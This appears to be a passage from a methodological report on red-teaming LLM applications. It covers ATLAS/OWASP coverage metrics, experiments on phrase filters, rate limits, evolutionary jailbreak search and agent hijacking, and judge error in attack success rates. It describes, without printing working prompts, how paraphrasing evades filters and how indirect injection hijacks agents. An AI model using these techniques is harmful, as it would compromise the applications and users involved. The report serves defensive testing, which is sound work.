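Researchers have published tables that set ATLAS and OWASP entries side by side. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a method for identifying threats to an LLM application, includes one for an early OWASP list that still ended with Model Theft. Such a table helps a tester find related entries, but it's a poor way to convert labels automatically. A similar choice arises in conventional security, where *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) compared experts' mappings of software vulnerabilities to ATT&CK with labels derived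 by following links through two other catalogues. It then trained its classifier only on the experts' mappings and kept the derived labels separate as a weak signal.

Some attacks have no catalogue entry. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) described five that were missing from ATLAS at the time, including adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model for a harmful purpose. So a library could have tests for every entry in a catalogue and still miss attacks that researchers already know about.

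### The same attack in three tools

System-prompt extraction is a good case for comparison because ATLAS has a specific entry for it. *Securing AI Systems* lists it as AML.T0056, separate from prompt injection and jailbreaks. Dreadnode, AdversaryPilot and Promptfoo put it elsewhere. Dreadnode's label appears above. AdversaryPilot, documented in *MITRE ATLAS AI Red Teaming Planner*, is an open-source program that recommends attacks for a given target. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* page groups tests by tactic.

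| Tool | ATLAS label for system-prompt extraction | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnode, with TAP | AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection | How the input reaches the model |
| AdversaryPilot | AML.T0051, prompt injection | The general method |
| Promptfoo | Reconnaissance and Exfiltration | Two aims the attacker might have |

Each choice makes some sense, since people usually extract a system prompt through prompt injection. But if a company ran all three tools and combined the reports by technique, AML.T0056 would appear untested even though every tool had tested for it.

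The OWASP labels also differ. Dreadnode uses the entry for system-prompt leakage, while AdversaryPilot's crosswalk maps everything under AML.T0051 to LLM01. That crosswalk uses older OWASP numbers, so LLM06, its label for training-data extraction, is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 list.

AdversaryPilot files several evasion attacks under AML.T0020, which Promptfoo's page names as Poison Training Data. This looks like a clear mistake, because an evasion attack makes small changes to an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, and it leaves the training data alone. A library whose only AML.T0020 tests were these would appear to cover poisoning without testing for it.

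### Whether labellers agree

No published study appears to have measured how often independent labellers agree when they assign ATLAS or OWASP entries to test probes. The closest is probably *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026). Two of its authors separately labelled 100 public notices of software flaws using OWASP's 2025 list and reached a kappa of 0.76 before discussing their differences. That is good agreement, given that 37% of the notices needed more than one label. But they shared a detailed written guideline, and each notice described a known flaw. A probe is harder to label because its consequences depend on the target.

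Researchers who label written reports of conventional attacks with ATT&CK techniques reach similar levels of agreement. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 across 114 techniques. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports values above 0.70 under a strict protocol. Many of the disagreements there arose where a sentence implied a technique without naming it.

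Labellers may find it harder to agree on what counts as one attack than on which class it belongs to. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, two coders reviewed the same literature and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. For those 164, the coders chose the same class 79% of the time, a kappa of 0.75. A coverage figure depends on both decisions, because it requires counting the tests as well as labelling them.

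Agreement is far lower among companies that label their own products. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, which sell software that watches computers for signs of attack. At least two of the products had rules for the same threat, such as a particular piece of malware, in 37 cases. No two products shared an ATT&CK technique for 19 of these threats, and the labels matched completely for only one. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

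Some of that disagreement is legitimate, since two products may look for different parts of the same malware's behaviour. But Virkud and colleagues also found a single command that would trigger a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic labelled their rules as tampering with access tokens, while Splunk labelled its rule as misuse of a command interpreter and of system processes. Like these vendors, makers of AI testing tools assign labels without a common guideline, so their agreement is probably closer to 12.5% than the academic kappas suggest.

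### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of catalogue entries for which a library has at least a stated number of tests, $k$:

$$C_k = \frac{\text{entries with at least } k \text{ tests}}{\text{all entries}}$$

Suppose a library has 100 probes, each labelled with one of a catalogue's ten entries, and the counts per entry are 70, 12, 10, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Eight entries have at least one probe, so $C_1$ is 80%. Only three have at least ten, so $C_{10}$ is 30%. Both figures are correct, but a vendor has an obvious reason to advertise the higher one.

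This lopsidedness occurs in real products. Virkud and colleagues found that 142 of Carbon Black's 867 rules, about 16%, were labeled with the same one of 191 ATT&CK techniques. In each of the three products, around 30% of techniques had one to five rules.

Extra labels can raise coverage without any new tests. If the developer takes ten of the 70 probes under the largest entry and also labels them with the seven entries that have the fewest probes, each of those seven gains ten tests. $C_1$ and $C_{10}$ both rise to 100%, but the library still contains the same 100 probes. Something similar can happen without any dishonesty, since even one simple probe in ZIRAN has four defensible labels. Promptfoo's ATLAS page fills 30 places with 24 plugins in the part that lists tests by tactic, and indirect prompt injection appears under three tactics. A reader can guard against this by asking for a second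 count that uses only each probe's main label. In the example, $C_{10}$ would then stay at 30%.

The number of categories behind a coverage percentage also needs checking. An example in Dreadnode's documentation shows "17% coverage (1/6 categories)" for the OWASP list, but the same documentation lists all ten entries, which would make the coverage 10%. Dreadnode also attaches its labels to findings, so a buyer should ask whether an entry counts as tested if the application withstood every attack under it.

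Coverage depends even more on which level of the catalogue is counted. Sixteen tests, one for each ATLAS tactic, would cover 100% of tactics but at most 16 of about 101 techniques. AdversaryPilot is advertised as mapping all 70 of its attacks to ATLAS, which means every attack has a label. The 51 attacks on its page fall under six techniques, about 6% of those in the catalogue, and 34 of the 51 are under prompt injection.

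### Entries that a chat message can't test

Promptfoo handles missing tests better than most on its ATLAS page, which lists all 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as "Coverage gap: no direct checks". The tactic stays in the set that users select, so it stays in the denominator of a coverage figure. But Promptfoo says further down the page that a full run tests the user's system "against all MITRE ATLAS tactics", which contradicts the table.

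Some of the other 15 tactics are mapped to tests that don't actually test them. Promptfoo defines Resource Development as attackers creating, buying or compromising what they need for a later attack. Its tests for this tactic ask the application for help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. Knowing that an application refuses such requests is useful, but an attacker can prepare tools and infrastructure without ever contacting it. Promptfoo also counts AI Attack Staging as covered. ZIRAN marks it as only partly covered, because ZIRAN carries out attacks but doesn't reproduce an attacker's preparations.

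Reconnaissance has a similar problem. A copy of the ATLAS text distributed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes attackers who read a company's technical blog to find out how it uses machine learning. A chat message can test whether an assistant reveals its instructions or which model it uses, but it can't show what the company's engineers have published.

For these entries, testers need access to something other than the chat window:

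| Entry | What chat inputs can show | A test that would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | Almost nothing about where a component came from | Offer the build process a harmless altered copy of a model or package and see whether it accepts the copy |
| Training-data poisoning (AML.T0020, part of LLM05:2026) | Bad behaviour, if the tester happens to hit the trigger | Add marked, harmless records to a copy of the training data, see whether the checks catch them, then train a test model and compare |
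| Reconnaissance | What the application reveals about itself | Search the company's papers, code and job advertisements as an outsider would |

The supply chain is a serious omission. Shifat and colleagues labelled 44 of their 100 notices as supply-chain problems, more than any other category, and 18 as prompt injection. Their sample is skewed towards supply-chain problems because the notices concern flaws in software packages, but these flaws can still be severe. One of the most common in their wider collection was unsafe data loading, where opening a file can run an attacker's code.

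Some tools partly cover poisoning. Promptfoo has tests for planted documents in an application's search system and for false entries in an agent's memory. The application reads this data after training, so neither test covers the training data itself. Iyer and colleagues also left training attacks out of their classification, although they found 414 types of them in the same papers.

Conventional security tools have gaps in the same places. Virkud and colleagues found 53 ATT&CK techniques for which none of the three products had a rule. Thirteen had no rule because they target systems other than the computers these products monitor, and eight because they take place on third-party sites. Even with their rules combined, the products covered only four of ten reconnaissance techniques and two of seven resource development techniques.

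A single kind of tool therefore can't sensibly reach 100% coverage. A mapping would be more useful if it separated entries the tool could test but doesn't from entries it can't test. *Security Framework Coverage*, documentation from the AI security vendor Lakera, does something similar for defences, with a column for controls that remain the customer's responsibility.

### What mapping is good for

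The best argument for mapping is that people describe the same attack in many ways. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one well-known jailbreak method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, across 376 papers. A common identifier lets two teams recognise that they have tested the same thing. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams look into ATLAS for this reason, and says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

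A mapping can also be used to plan tests. Srivastava and colleagues suggest writing down, for each OWASP entry, the seeds, the transformations, what counts as a violation and what to do about a failure, then running the tests automatically as the software changes. An auditor could use this record to trace an entry to the exact input and reply. Dreadnode offers its labels as evidence for regulators that a company has carried out adversarial testing.

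Mapping is most convincing when it reveals a gap. Iyer and colleagues placed three widely used test sets, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, on a grid of four attacker aims and six kinds of technique. The three sets reached at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. None of them includes attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks of that kind had made models produce 46 times as much text. The size of the test sets, which contain hundreds of cases each, would not have revealed this gap. The 25% figure deserves less weight because it depends on how the researchers drew the grid. For example, the test sets reach the cell for data theft by indirect injection, but that cell contains no attacks in the researchers' own classification, which puts nearly all indirect injections under hijacking.

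Coverage is misleading when people treat it as a measure of safety. Experience with ATT&CK suggests that a shared vocabulary can encourage box-ticking, though Thoughtworks hopes it will do the opposite. The three products that Virkud and colleagues studied covered 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques. When they removed the rules with low or medium risk ratings, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took the figure as a definite sign of security. MITRE's own guidelines warn users not to treat covering a technique as a win.

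*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) warns that an AI application could pass a fixed set of OWASP tests with one filter for suspicious phrases, but an attacker could still get through by rewording the request. The coverage figure would be the same with or without the filter.

Low coverage is a good reason to delay a release, but high coverage is a weak reason to approve one, because an entry with only one test may still be nearly untested. Dreadnode recommends its coverage data for go/no-go decisions and mentions low coverage and high attack success rates as grounds for holding a model back. That use is reasonable, provided nobody treats high coverage and low attack success rates as proof of safety.

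### Counting the ways to carry out an attack

MITRE has started to address the same problem for ATT&CK. Security teams often display their coverage as a heatmap, a chart that marks covered techniques in green. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can mark the same technique green and differ greatly in their ability to detect it. Her team at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense proposes counting implementations, the distinct ways to carry out a technique. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program on a schedule can use PowerShell, a command-line tool or a direct change to the registry, and each leaves different traces. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the team's coverage of that technique is 2/8.

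Feffer adds two measures of quality, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid a rule. A rule that looks for a particular file name is not very robust, because the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A free calculator works out all three measures from a team's rules. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports that high technique coverage hid gaps in implementations when it applied the approach to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon.

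The idea of implementations would also work well for AI testing. Suppose a team can name eight ways to deliver an indirect prompt injection, such as a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or a tool description. A library with 500 web-page tests and 100 email tests would score 2/8 for AML.T0051.001, and adding 400 more web-page tests wouldn't change the score. The quality measures need more adaptation because they describe a defender's rules rather than an attacker's inputs.

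To measure coverage as a fraction of a technique's implementations, somebody would first have to list them. Feffer's team started from ATT&CK's examples and the tests in Atomic Red Team, and used a language model to break them into steps. For AI attacks, a list could start from the classification by Iyer and colleagues, which divides prompt injection into 47 types. But 60 of its 507 types are catch-alls that each hold at least ten different attacks, and one holds 126. The coders in *Agents of Chaos* had similar trouble separating one attack from another. One team could easily list eight implementations of a technique and another team twenty, so the same library would score 2/8 or 2/20. The fraction would still be useful if each team published its list, because readers could see which implementations had no tests.

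## Controlled experiments on what library tests find and miss

Researchers can find out whether a library's tests would catch a real weakness by running them against a target whose defences they know, then changing the defences or the attacks and comparing the results. A coverage figure doesn't show this. Most published experiments of this kind are small, and the papers on two of them include claims that their own tables don't support.

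### Seventeen probes against four artificial targets

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Alexandre Maiorano examines which kind of defence stops which OWASP risk. Maiorano wrote four small programs that imitate an LLM application but contain no language model. They repeat the prompt or return a prepared reply, and the undefended one reveals planted secrets when prompted in the right way.

One target has no defences. Another has only a phrase filter, which blocks any request that matches one of eight text patterns typical of famous jailbreaks. A third has only budget limits: a cap on reply length, a single permitted model, and a maximum of five requests per second from each sender. The fully defended target has the filter and the limits, requires authentication before it lists its tools, and strips credentials and personal data from its replies.

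Before the first run, Maiorano finalized a library of 17 probes in five categories of OWASP's 2025 list and recorded the result expected from each target. This is good practice because it stops an author from adjusting the tests until the results look tidy. The scanner sends each probe to several addresses on the target, so one probe can produce more than one finding.

| Risk (2025 numbering) | Probes | No defences | Phrase filter only | Budget limits only | All defences |
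|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (LLM01) | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System-prompt leakage (LLM07) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 17 | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano ran the scanner ten times on each target and got the same counts every time. But the targets are deterministic, so the repeats add almost no evidence about a real model, whose replies vary.

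Maiorano concludes from these counts that the phrase filter stops jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage, budget limits stop disclosure and unbounded consumption, and excessive agency requires the full set of defences. The table doesn't support such a clear division. The method credits a defence with stopping a category if that category's findings disappear when the defence is added. By that rule, the budget limits would be credited with four of the five categories, including jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage, even though they don't check the wording of requests.

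Maiorano explains that the scanner sent more than five requests per second, so the target began to reject everything, including jailbreak probes that would have worked at a slower pace. Three of the 20 recorded predictions failed for this reason, all on the target with only budget limits. The rejections also explain the zero for disclosure, which Maiorano calls coincidental in the discussion but credits to the budget limits in the abstract.

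The claim about excessive agency is also too broad. The findings disappeared on the only target that required authentication before listing its tools. Authentication alone would probably have been enough to remove them, but the experiment did not test it without the other defences. The table does support the narrower claims that the filter stopped the jailbreak and leakage probes used here, and that the budget limits stopped these attempts at excessive use.

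A scanner that triggers a rate limit can produce a clean report on a vulnerable application. In an early version of a later test, Maiorano sent 360 requests in quick succession, and both targets with rate limits appeared to block at least 98% of them. With a pause of 0.3 seconds between requests, the target with only budget limits blocked none, and the fully defended target blocked 10% of the original prompts. Testers should therefore count any request rejected for arriving too quickly as untested.

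### Rewording the attacks

The later test used a larger set of 60 prompts in the same five categories. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and was told to keep the aim of the attack but avoid its telltale words. The phrase filter blocked 4 of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of their 100 paraphrases (5%). For system-prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals (25%) and none of their 40 paraphrases.

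The filter missed four out of five jailbreaks before anybody had reworded them, which is more striking than the later fall in its block rate. In the first experiment, the same filter had left no jailbreak findings, but that perfect score was close to guaranteed because the six jailbreak probes and the filter's eight patterns draw on nearly the same list of famous attacks. A team that writes its filter and its tests from the same public list can easily get the same perfect score.

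The size of the fall is uncertain because the counts are small and the significance tests wrongly treat five paraphrases of one prompt as independent. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they still had the same aim. Some fall was almost inevitable, because the paraphrasing model had instructions to avoid words that reveal an attack. Still, the direction is hardly in doubt, since a filter that matches certain words will miss an attack that uses others.

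Maiorano also reports that the budget limits held up under paraphrasing, but their block rate was 0% both before and after, so it could not have fallen. Rate limits ignore wording by design, but this experiment adds no evidence of that.

A fifth target put a real Gemini model behind the full set of defences. It blocked exactly as many prompts as the filter alone, 6 of 60 originals and 5 of 300 paraphrases. This is more likely because the script missed Gemini's own refusals than because, as Maiorano infers, the model's safety training added nothing measurable. The script counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the filter's fixed refusal phrase or came with an error code. Gemini would usually refuse in other words, and the script would then record the attack as unblocked. The script also didn't check whether the unblocked replies contained anything harmful, so the 10% block rate on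 the originals doesn't mean that 90% of those attacks worked.

Maiorano has published the targets, prompts and results, so other researchers can check the block rates. The scanner itself is proprietary.

### Evolved prompts against a static library

In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Jannawar (2026) used a real model and a larger library. The library's 279 prompts come from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and research papers. Of these, 197 suit an ordinary chatbot, and the other 82 are for applications that look up documents.

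Jannawar built three targets around a locally hosted model. The baseline chatbot has basic safety instructions, and the hardened one has longer instructions to resist injections and keep to its role. The third target adds a document search to the hardened chatbot, with some documents off limits to the user. GPT-4o judged each attack a success, a possible success or a failure.

Tests with the static library showed that the hardening had worked. Clear and possible attack successes fell from 111 of the 197 applicable prompts (56%) to 38 (19%). The thesis gives lower figures, 40% and 14%, because it divides by all 279 prompts, including 82 that did not apply to either chatbot. Successes fell from 19 to 5 among the 25 attacks framed as stories, but only from 17 to 9 among encoded and disguised attacks. The tests also revealed a new weakness after Jannawar added the document search, when 33 of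 the 82 document prompts succeeded.

Jannawar then tried an evolutionary search that starts from ten jailbreaks in the library. In each generation, the program sends 20 prompts to the target, and GPT-4o rewrites the best of them for the next generation. A formula scores each reply from 0 to 1, giving most weight to text that looks like credentials or hidden instructions, keywords related to the attacker's goal, and the absence of refusal phrases. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a "breakthrough". The search produced one in the third generation on the baseline chatbot, the fifth on the hardened chatbot and the fourth on the chatbot with document search.

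In the thesis's tables, all three targets failed many of the static prompts, and the hardened chatbot failed 34 of them outright. This contradicts the abstract, which describes targets that resisted the full static library but failed against evolved prompts within three to five generations. Two of the ten jailbreaks that seeded the search had already worked on the hardened chatbot. The thesis also mentions deployments that resisted every static prompt, but it gives no separate results for them.

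Other details weaken the claim. Jannawar ran the search only once on each target. According to the thesis, the search used its default settings, which stop it after three generations, yet two of the breakthroughs came later. Parts of the results chapter still describe outcomes as "expected". The formula could also reward a reply in which the model invents plausible hidden instructions. Jannawar presents the single runs as proof that evolved prompts can beat a target that a static library can't, but proving this would require a target that had passed the library's tests.

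A better test would start with such a target and give the same number of queries to each of three methods: repeating the static prompts, paraphrasing them at random and evolving them. Without the first two for comparison, we can't tell whether a success comes from the evolutionary search or just from more attempts. The thesis tried each static prompt only once, and some that failed might have succeeded on a second or third try.

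The thesis contains one small example of adaptation helping. Jannawar wrote ten prompts aimed at the restricted documents, and four succeeded. After seeing some of the results, Jannawar wrote ten more, and seven succeeded. Twenty prompts are too few to establish much, but the improvement is what one would expect if a tester learns from the target's replies.

### Known attacks and newly designed ones

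The strongest evidence on new attacks is older and concerns AI agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out an attacker's task.

The target was an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, in the public test environment AgentDojo. The upgraded model resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new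 one 81%.

The team measured success on separate tasks, so it can't have tailored the attacks to the emails and files in the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, although the team had designed them only for office work. More effort went into attacking this model with the new attacks, since experts had studied it and the existing attacks were general. But a determined attacker can put in the same effort, so the 81% is the more relevant figure for an organisation that expects one. The exact numbers apply to one model, now two years old.

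CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25. Some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others, because if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the tasks would have succeeded within 25 attempts.

A later study, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (early 2026), covers more models. It describes a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models weren't always more secure. The contest didn't test the flagship models of mid-2026, which came out later.

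The organisers also tried successful attacks on other models after the contest. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A strong model may therefore easily pass a test built from attacks that worked on weak models, while attacks that have beaten a strong model are useful for testing both. CAISI notes that models are getting better at resisting known static attacks, so libraries of older successful attacks are likely to find less and less on new models.

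### Automated and manual testing

Jannawar also compared automated testing with an hour of manual testing on the hardened chatbot.

| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | About 18 minutes | About 60 minutes |
| Time to the first finding | About 3 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Successful attacks | 34 | 16 |
| OWASP categories reached | 5 | 3 |
| Findings that the other method missed | 4 | 1 |

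Automated testing was clearly faster here, although the 18 minutes don't include building the library. The two methods differed less in what they found than in their totals. The automated method had 34 successes but only four findings that the manual session missed, so many of the 34 probably exploited the same few weaknesses. The static library had the same total on this target, which suggests that the evolved prompts added no successes. The manual testing was one session by one person, apparently Jannawar, who also built the library and the target, so it is a weak basis for judging human testers in general.

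Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, made a broader comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their system uses a language model to write attacks in six categories, then alters them and keeps those that work or add variety. The categories include data theft and tool misuse, as well as concealed goals and deliberate underperformance, which aren't on the OWASP list.

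The system found 47 vulnerabilities and three human experts found 12, so the paper claims a 3.9-fold advantage with equal numbers of queries. Templates from public collections found 18, and an existing automated method called AdvPrompter found 23, so the advantage over the best alternative is about twofold. The result also depends on the categories, which Wei and colleagues chose and wrote attack instructions for. Vulnerabilities in some categories, such as concealed goals, are hard to confirm from the text of a reply.

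Wei and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. It found 35 vulnerabilities without the evolutionary step and only 28 without the collection of known attacks that it starts from. In this experiment, then, adaptive testing depended on the library, which mattered more than the method of altering it. When they removed the requirement to cover all the categories, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but in only two of the six categories. An adaptive tool can thus find many vulnerabilities while leaving most kinds of weakness unexamined.

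People still seem better than software at finding new kinds of attack. The attacks that raised CAISI's success rate from 11% to 81% came from a red-teaming exercise by specialists, and human contestants beat all 13 models in the later competition. It makes sense to have software run known attacks and their variations while specialists look for attacks that aren't in any library yet.

### What a failed test proves, and what a passed one does

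One successful attack from a library is enough to show that an application has a weakness. Passing the whole library doesn't show that the application has none, because a tester would have to rule out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

Reported failures are only as reliable as the method used to judge the replies. Maiorano's scanner also ran ordinary web-security tests, and these still produced 37 findings on the fully defended target. Most were false alarms, because the scanner mistook the target's refusal message for a sign that an injection had worked. Jannawar avoided this problem in the document tests by planting random strings in ten restricted documents. If one of these strings appears in a reply, it proves that the application revealed restricted text, so no judge needs to interpret the reply. Four of the ten strings appeared in replies.

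A confirmed failure doesn't establish how serious the weakness is. One of the five tasks in CAISI's evaluation was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Each would count as one successful hijacking, although the second is much more serious.

A pass, at best, shows that the application resisted those inputs, in that configuration, as many times as the tester tried them. It's tempting to claim more with the help of statistics. Suppose a library is a random sample of $n$ attacks and the application resists them all. The upper 95% confidence limit on the share of attacks that would succeed is then

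$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 17 probes, the exact limit is about 16%, and for 300 it's 1%. But the calculation assumes that attackers draw from the same collection as the tester, and a library contains only attacks that somebody has already found and written down. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this. In CAISI's evaluation, a thousand more runs of the strongest existing attack would have given a more precise estimate of its 11% success rate, but would not have revealed a new attack that would succeed 81% of the time.

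Passing a library test is still useful because many attackers use published attacks, which are freely available, and an application that fails against one of them is vulnerable even if it resists other attacks. But a report should describe the result as "resisted these 300 attacks, five tries each" and avoid phrases like "secure against prompt injection".

### Fixed tests as a check between releases

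Fixed tests are most useful when a team wants to check for a regression, meaning that a new release is worse than the last one. The team needs to test both releases on the same inputs, even if those inputs don't represent everything an attacker might do. An adaptive test can't provide this comparison because its inputs change from run to run.

Jannawar recommends running part of the library whenever a team changes the model, its fine-tuning or its system prompt. The thesis's results on the baseline and hardened chatbots show that a static library can detect a large difference. Wei and colleagues also advise running tests on a schedule to track regressions. Their system writes new attacks each time, so this means replaying saved prompts.

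Replies vary by chance, so a small change in the total number of successful attacks may mean nothing. Comparing results prompt by prompt is more informative. Suppose a team runs 200 prompts once on each release and ten verdicts change, with eight attacks newly succeeding and two newly failing. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of a regression. The team should rerun those ten prompts, perhaps 20 times each on both releases, before it delays the launch or dismisses the change.

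Fixed tests can detect a regression only in the behaviour they exercise. If a developer adds a phrase filter like Maiorano's but also weakens the application's other defences, the fixed tests may show an improvement even though reworded attacks succeed more often. A team can guard against this by keeping a second fixed set, made of paraphrases of the same attacks, hidden from the developers who write the filters. If results improve on the original set but not on the paraphrases, the new release is probably just blocking the original wording.

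## How scoring errors change the results

Every attack success rate comes from a judge, and judges sometimes count failed attacks as successes or miss attacks that worked. When real successes are rare, as they should be on a well-defended application, even a fairly accurate judge can report several times the true number.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and language-model judges

A keyword rule takes almost no compute, less than any other judge, and always gives the same verdict on the same text. Early jailbreak studies used such a rule, counting an attack as a success if the reply didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, as Mu explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). But this treats every non-refusal as a success, even when the model changes the subject or replies with nonsense that doesn't help the attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*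 (2025) tried a rule of this kind on 100 replies, about half of them real jailbreaks, and the rule counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort replies into successes and failures. Most recent ones are language models with extra training. A classifier's mistakes depend on its training, and one common mistake is to miss a partial success. *MetaBreak* (2025) checked the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a set of tests for refusals, and found that it missed replies in which the target began to give harmful content, then stopped and refused. An attacker would still have the part of the answer that came before the refusal, but the judge probably gave too much weight to the ending.

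A language-model judge is a general chat model with written instructions on what counts as success. It can apply a detailed definition, but it may accept a useless answer that sounds harmful. *JailMeter* (2026) tested several judges on 330 replies, 73 of which people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakRadar, a jailbreak benchmark, caught 98.63% of the real successes, but only 29.09% of the successes it reported were real, because it tended to accept any reply that agreed to help. It would have reported an attack success rate of about 75%, compared with 22% from the human labels.

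Other language-model judges err in the opposite direction. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave the same 596 replies to one trained classifier and three small chat models, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of three people. The counts below are calculated from Gao's published error rates.

| Judge | Real successes found (of 270) | Failed attacks counted as successes (of 326) | ASR it would report |
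|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The three chat models were small and dated, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger model would probably do better. Still, the reported attack success rate ranges from 3% to 53%, even though the replies were identical in every row.

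The same judging method can have very different error rates in different setups. *JailMeter* found that StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a reply is, caught only 25.71% of the real successes. Mu ran StrongREJECT on the same data set with a different setup, and Mu's figures imply that it caught about 89%. Mu used a recent Qwen model with its safety training removed, so that the judge wouldn't refuse to read harmful text. The underlying model may explain much of the gap, though the scoring threshold could also have differed.

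Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES did best on both, with 92.3% and 95.2% of its verdicts matching the human labels. It splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each, which makes it harder for an empty answer to pass. JADES and one of the sets come from the same developers, but JADES also led on the other set. Both sets are in English and use replies from older models, so the ranking may not hold for other languages or current models.

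Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. In the set of 330 replies, a judge that marked every attack as a failure would be right 78% of the time. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but Mu's figures imply that 30 of the 85 successes it reported were false and that it missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancelled out, so its ASR came to 26%, close to the true 22%. However, a developer working through its findings would have spent about a third of their effort on false successes.

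### Correcting a success rate

Two error rates are enough to predict what a judge will report. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Then

$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{true ASR} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true ASR}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

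Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests, of which 2% succeed, and scores them with a judge that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The judge catches 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly counts 49 of the 980 failures as successes, for a total of 67. The reported ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, and only 27% of the reported successes are real.

If the team knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true ASR:

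$$\text{true ASR} = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

The same judge would count 50 successes against an application that resisted every attack. Its errors would also make improvements harder to see. If a repair halved the true ASR to 1%, the reported total would fall only from 67 to about 59, and the team could easily mistake that drop for chance.

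The correction works poorly when successes are rare, because it subtracts two similar numbers. If the team estimated the 5% from 100 failed attacks that people had labelled, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The corrected ASR could then be anything from zero to about 5%. With only 67 reported successes, it's better to have a person read them all. That would leave the 18 real ones, and dividing 18 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 20.

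For judges that count too many successes, Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This works only if successes are about as common in the new tests as in the set used to measure the precision. In Gao's set, 45% of the replies were harmful, and the HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% and a false-positive rate of about 16%. On an application with a true ASR of 2%, the classifier would report nearly 18%, and multiplying by 0.835 would lower that only to about 15%. The formula with sensitivity and false-positive rate avoids this problem, provided both rates still hold for the new replies.

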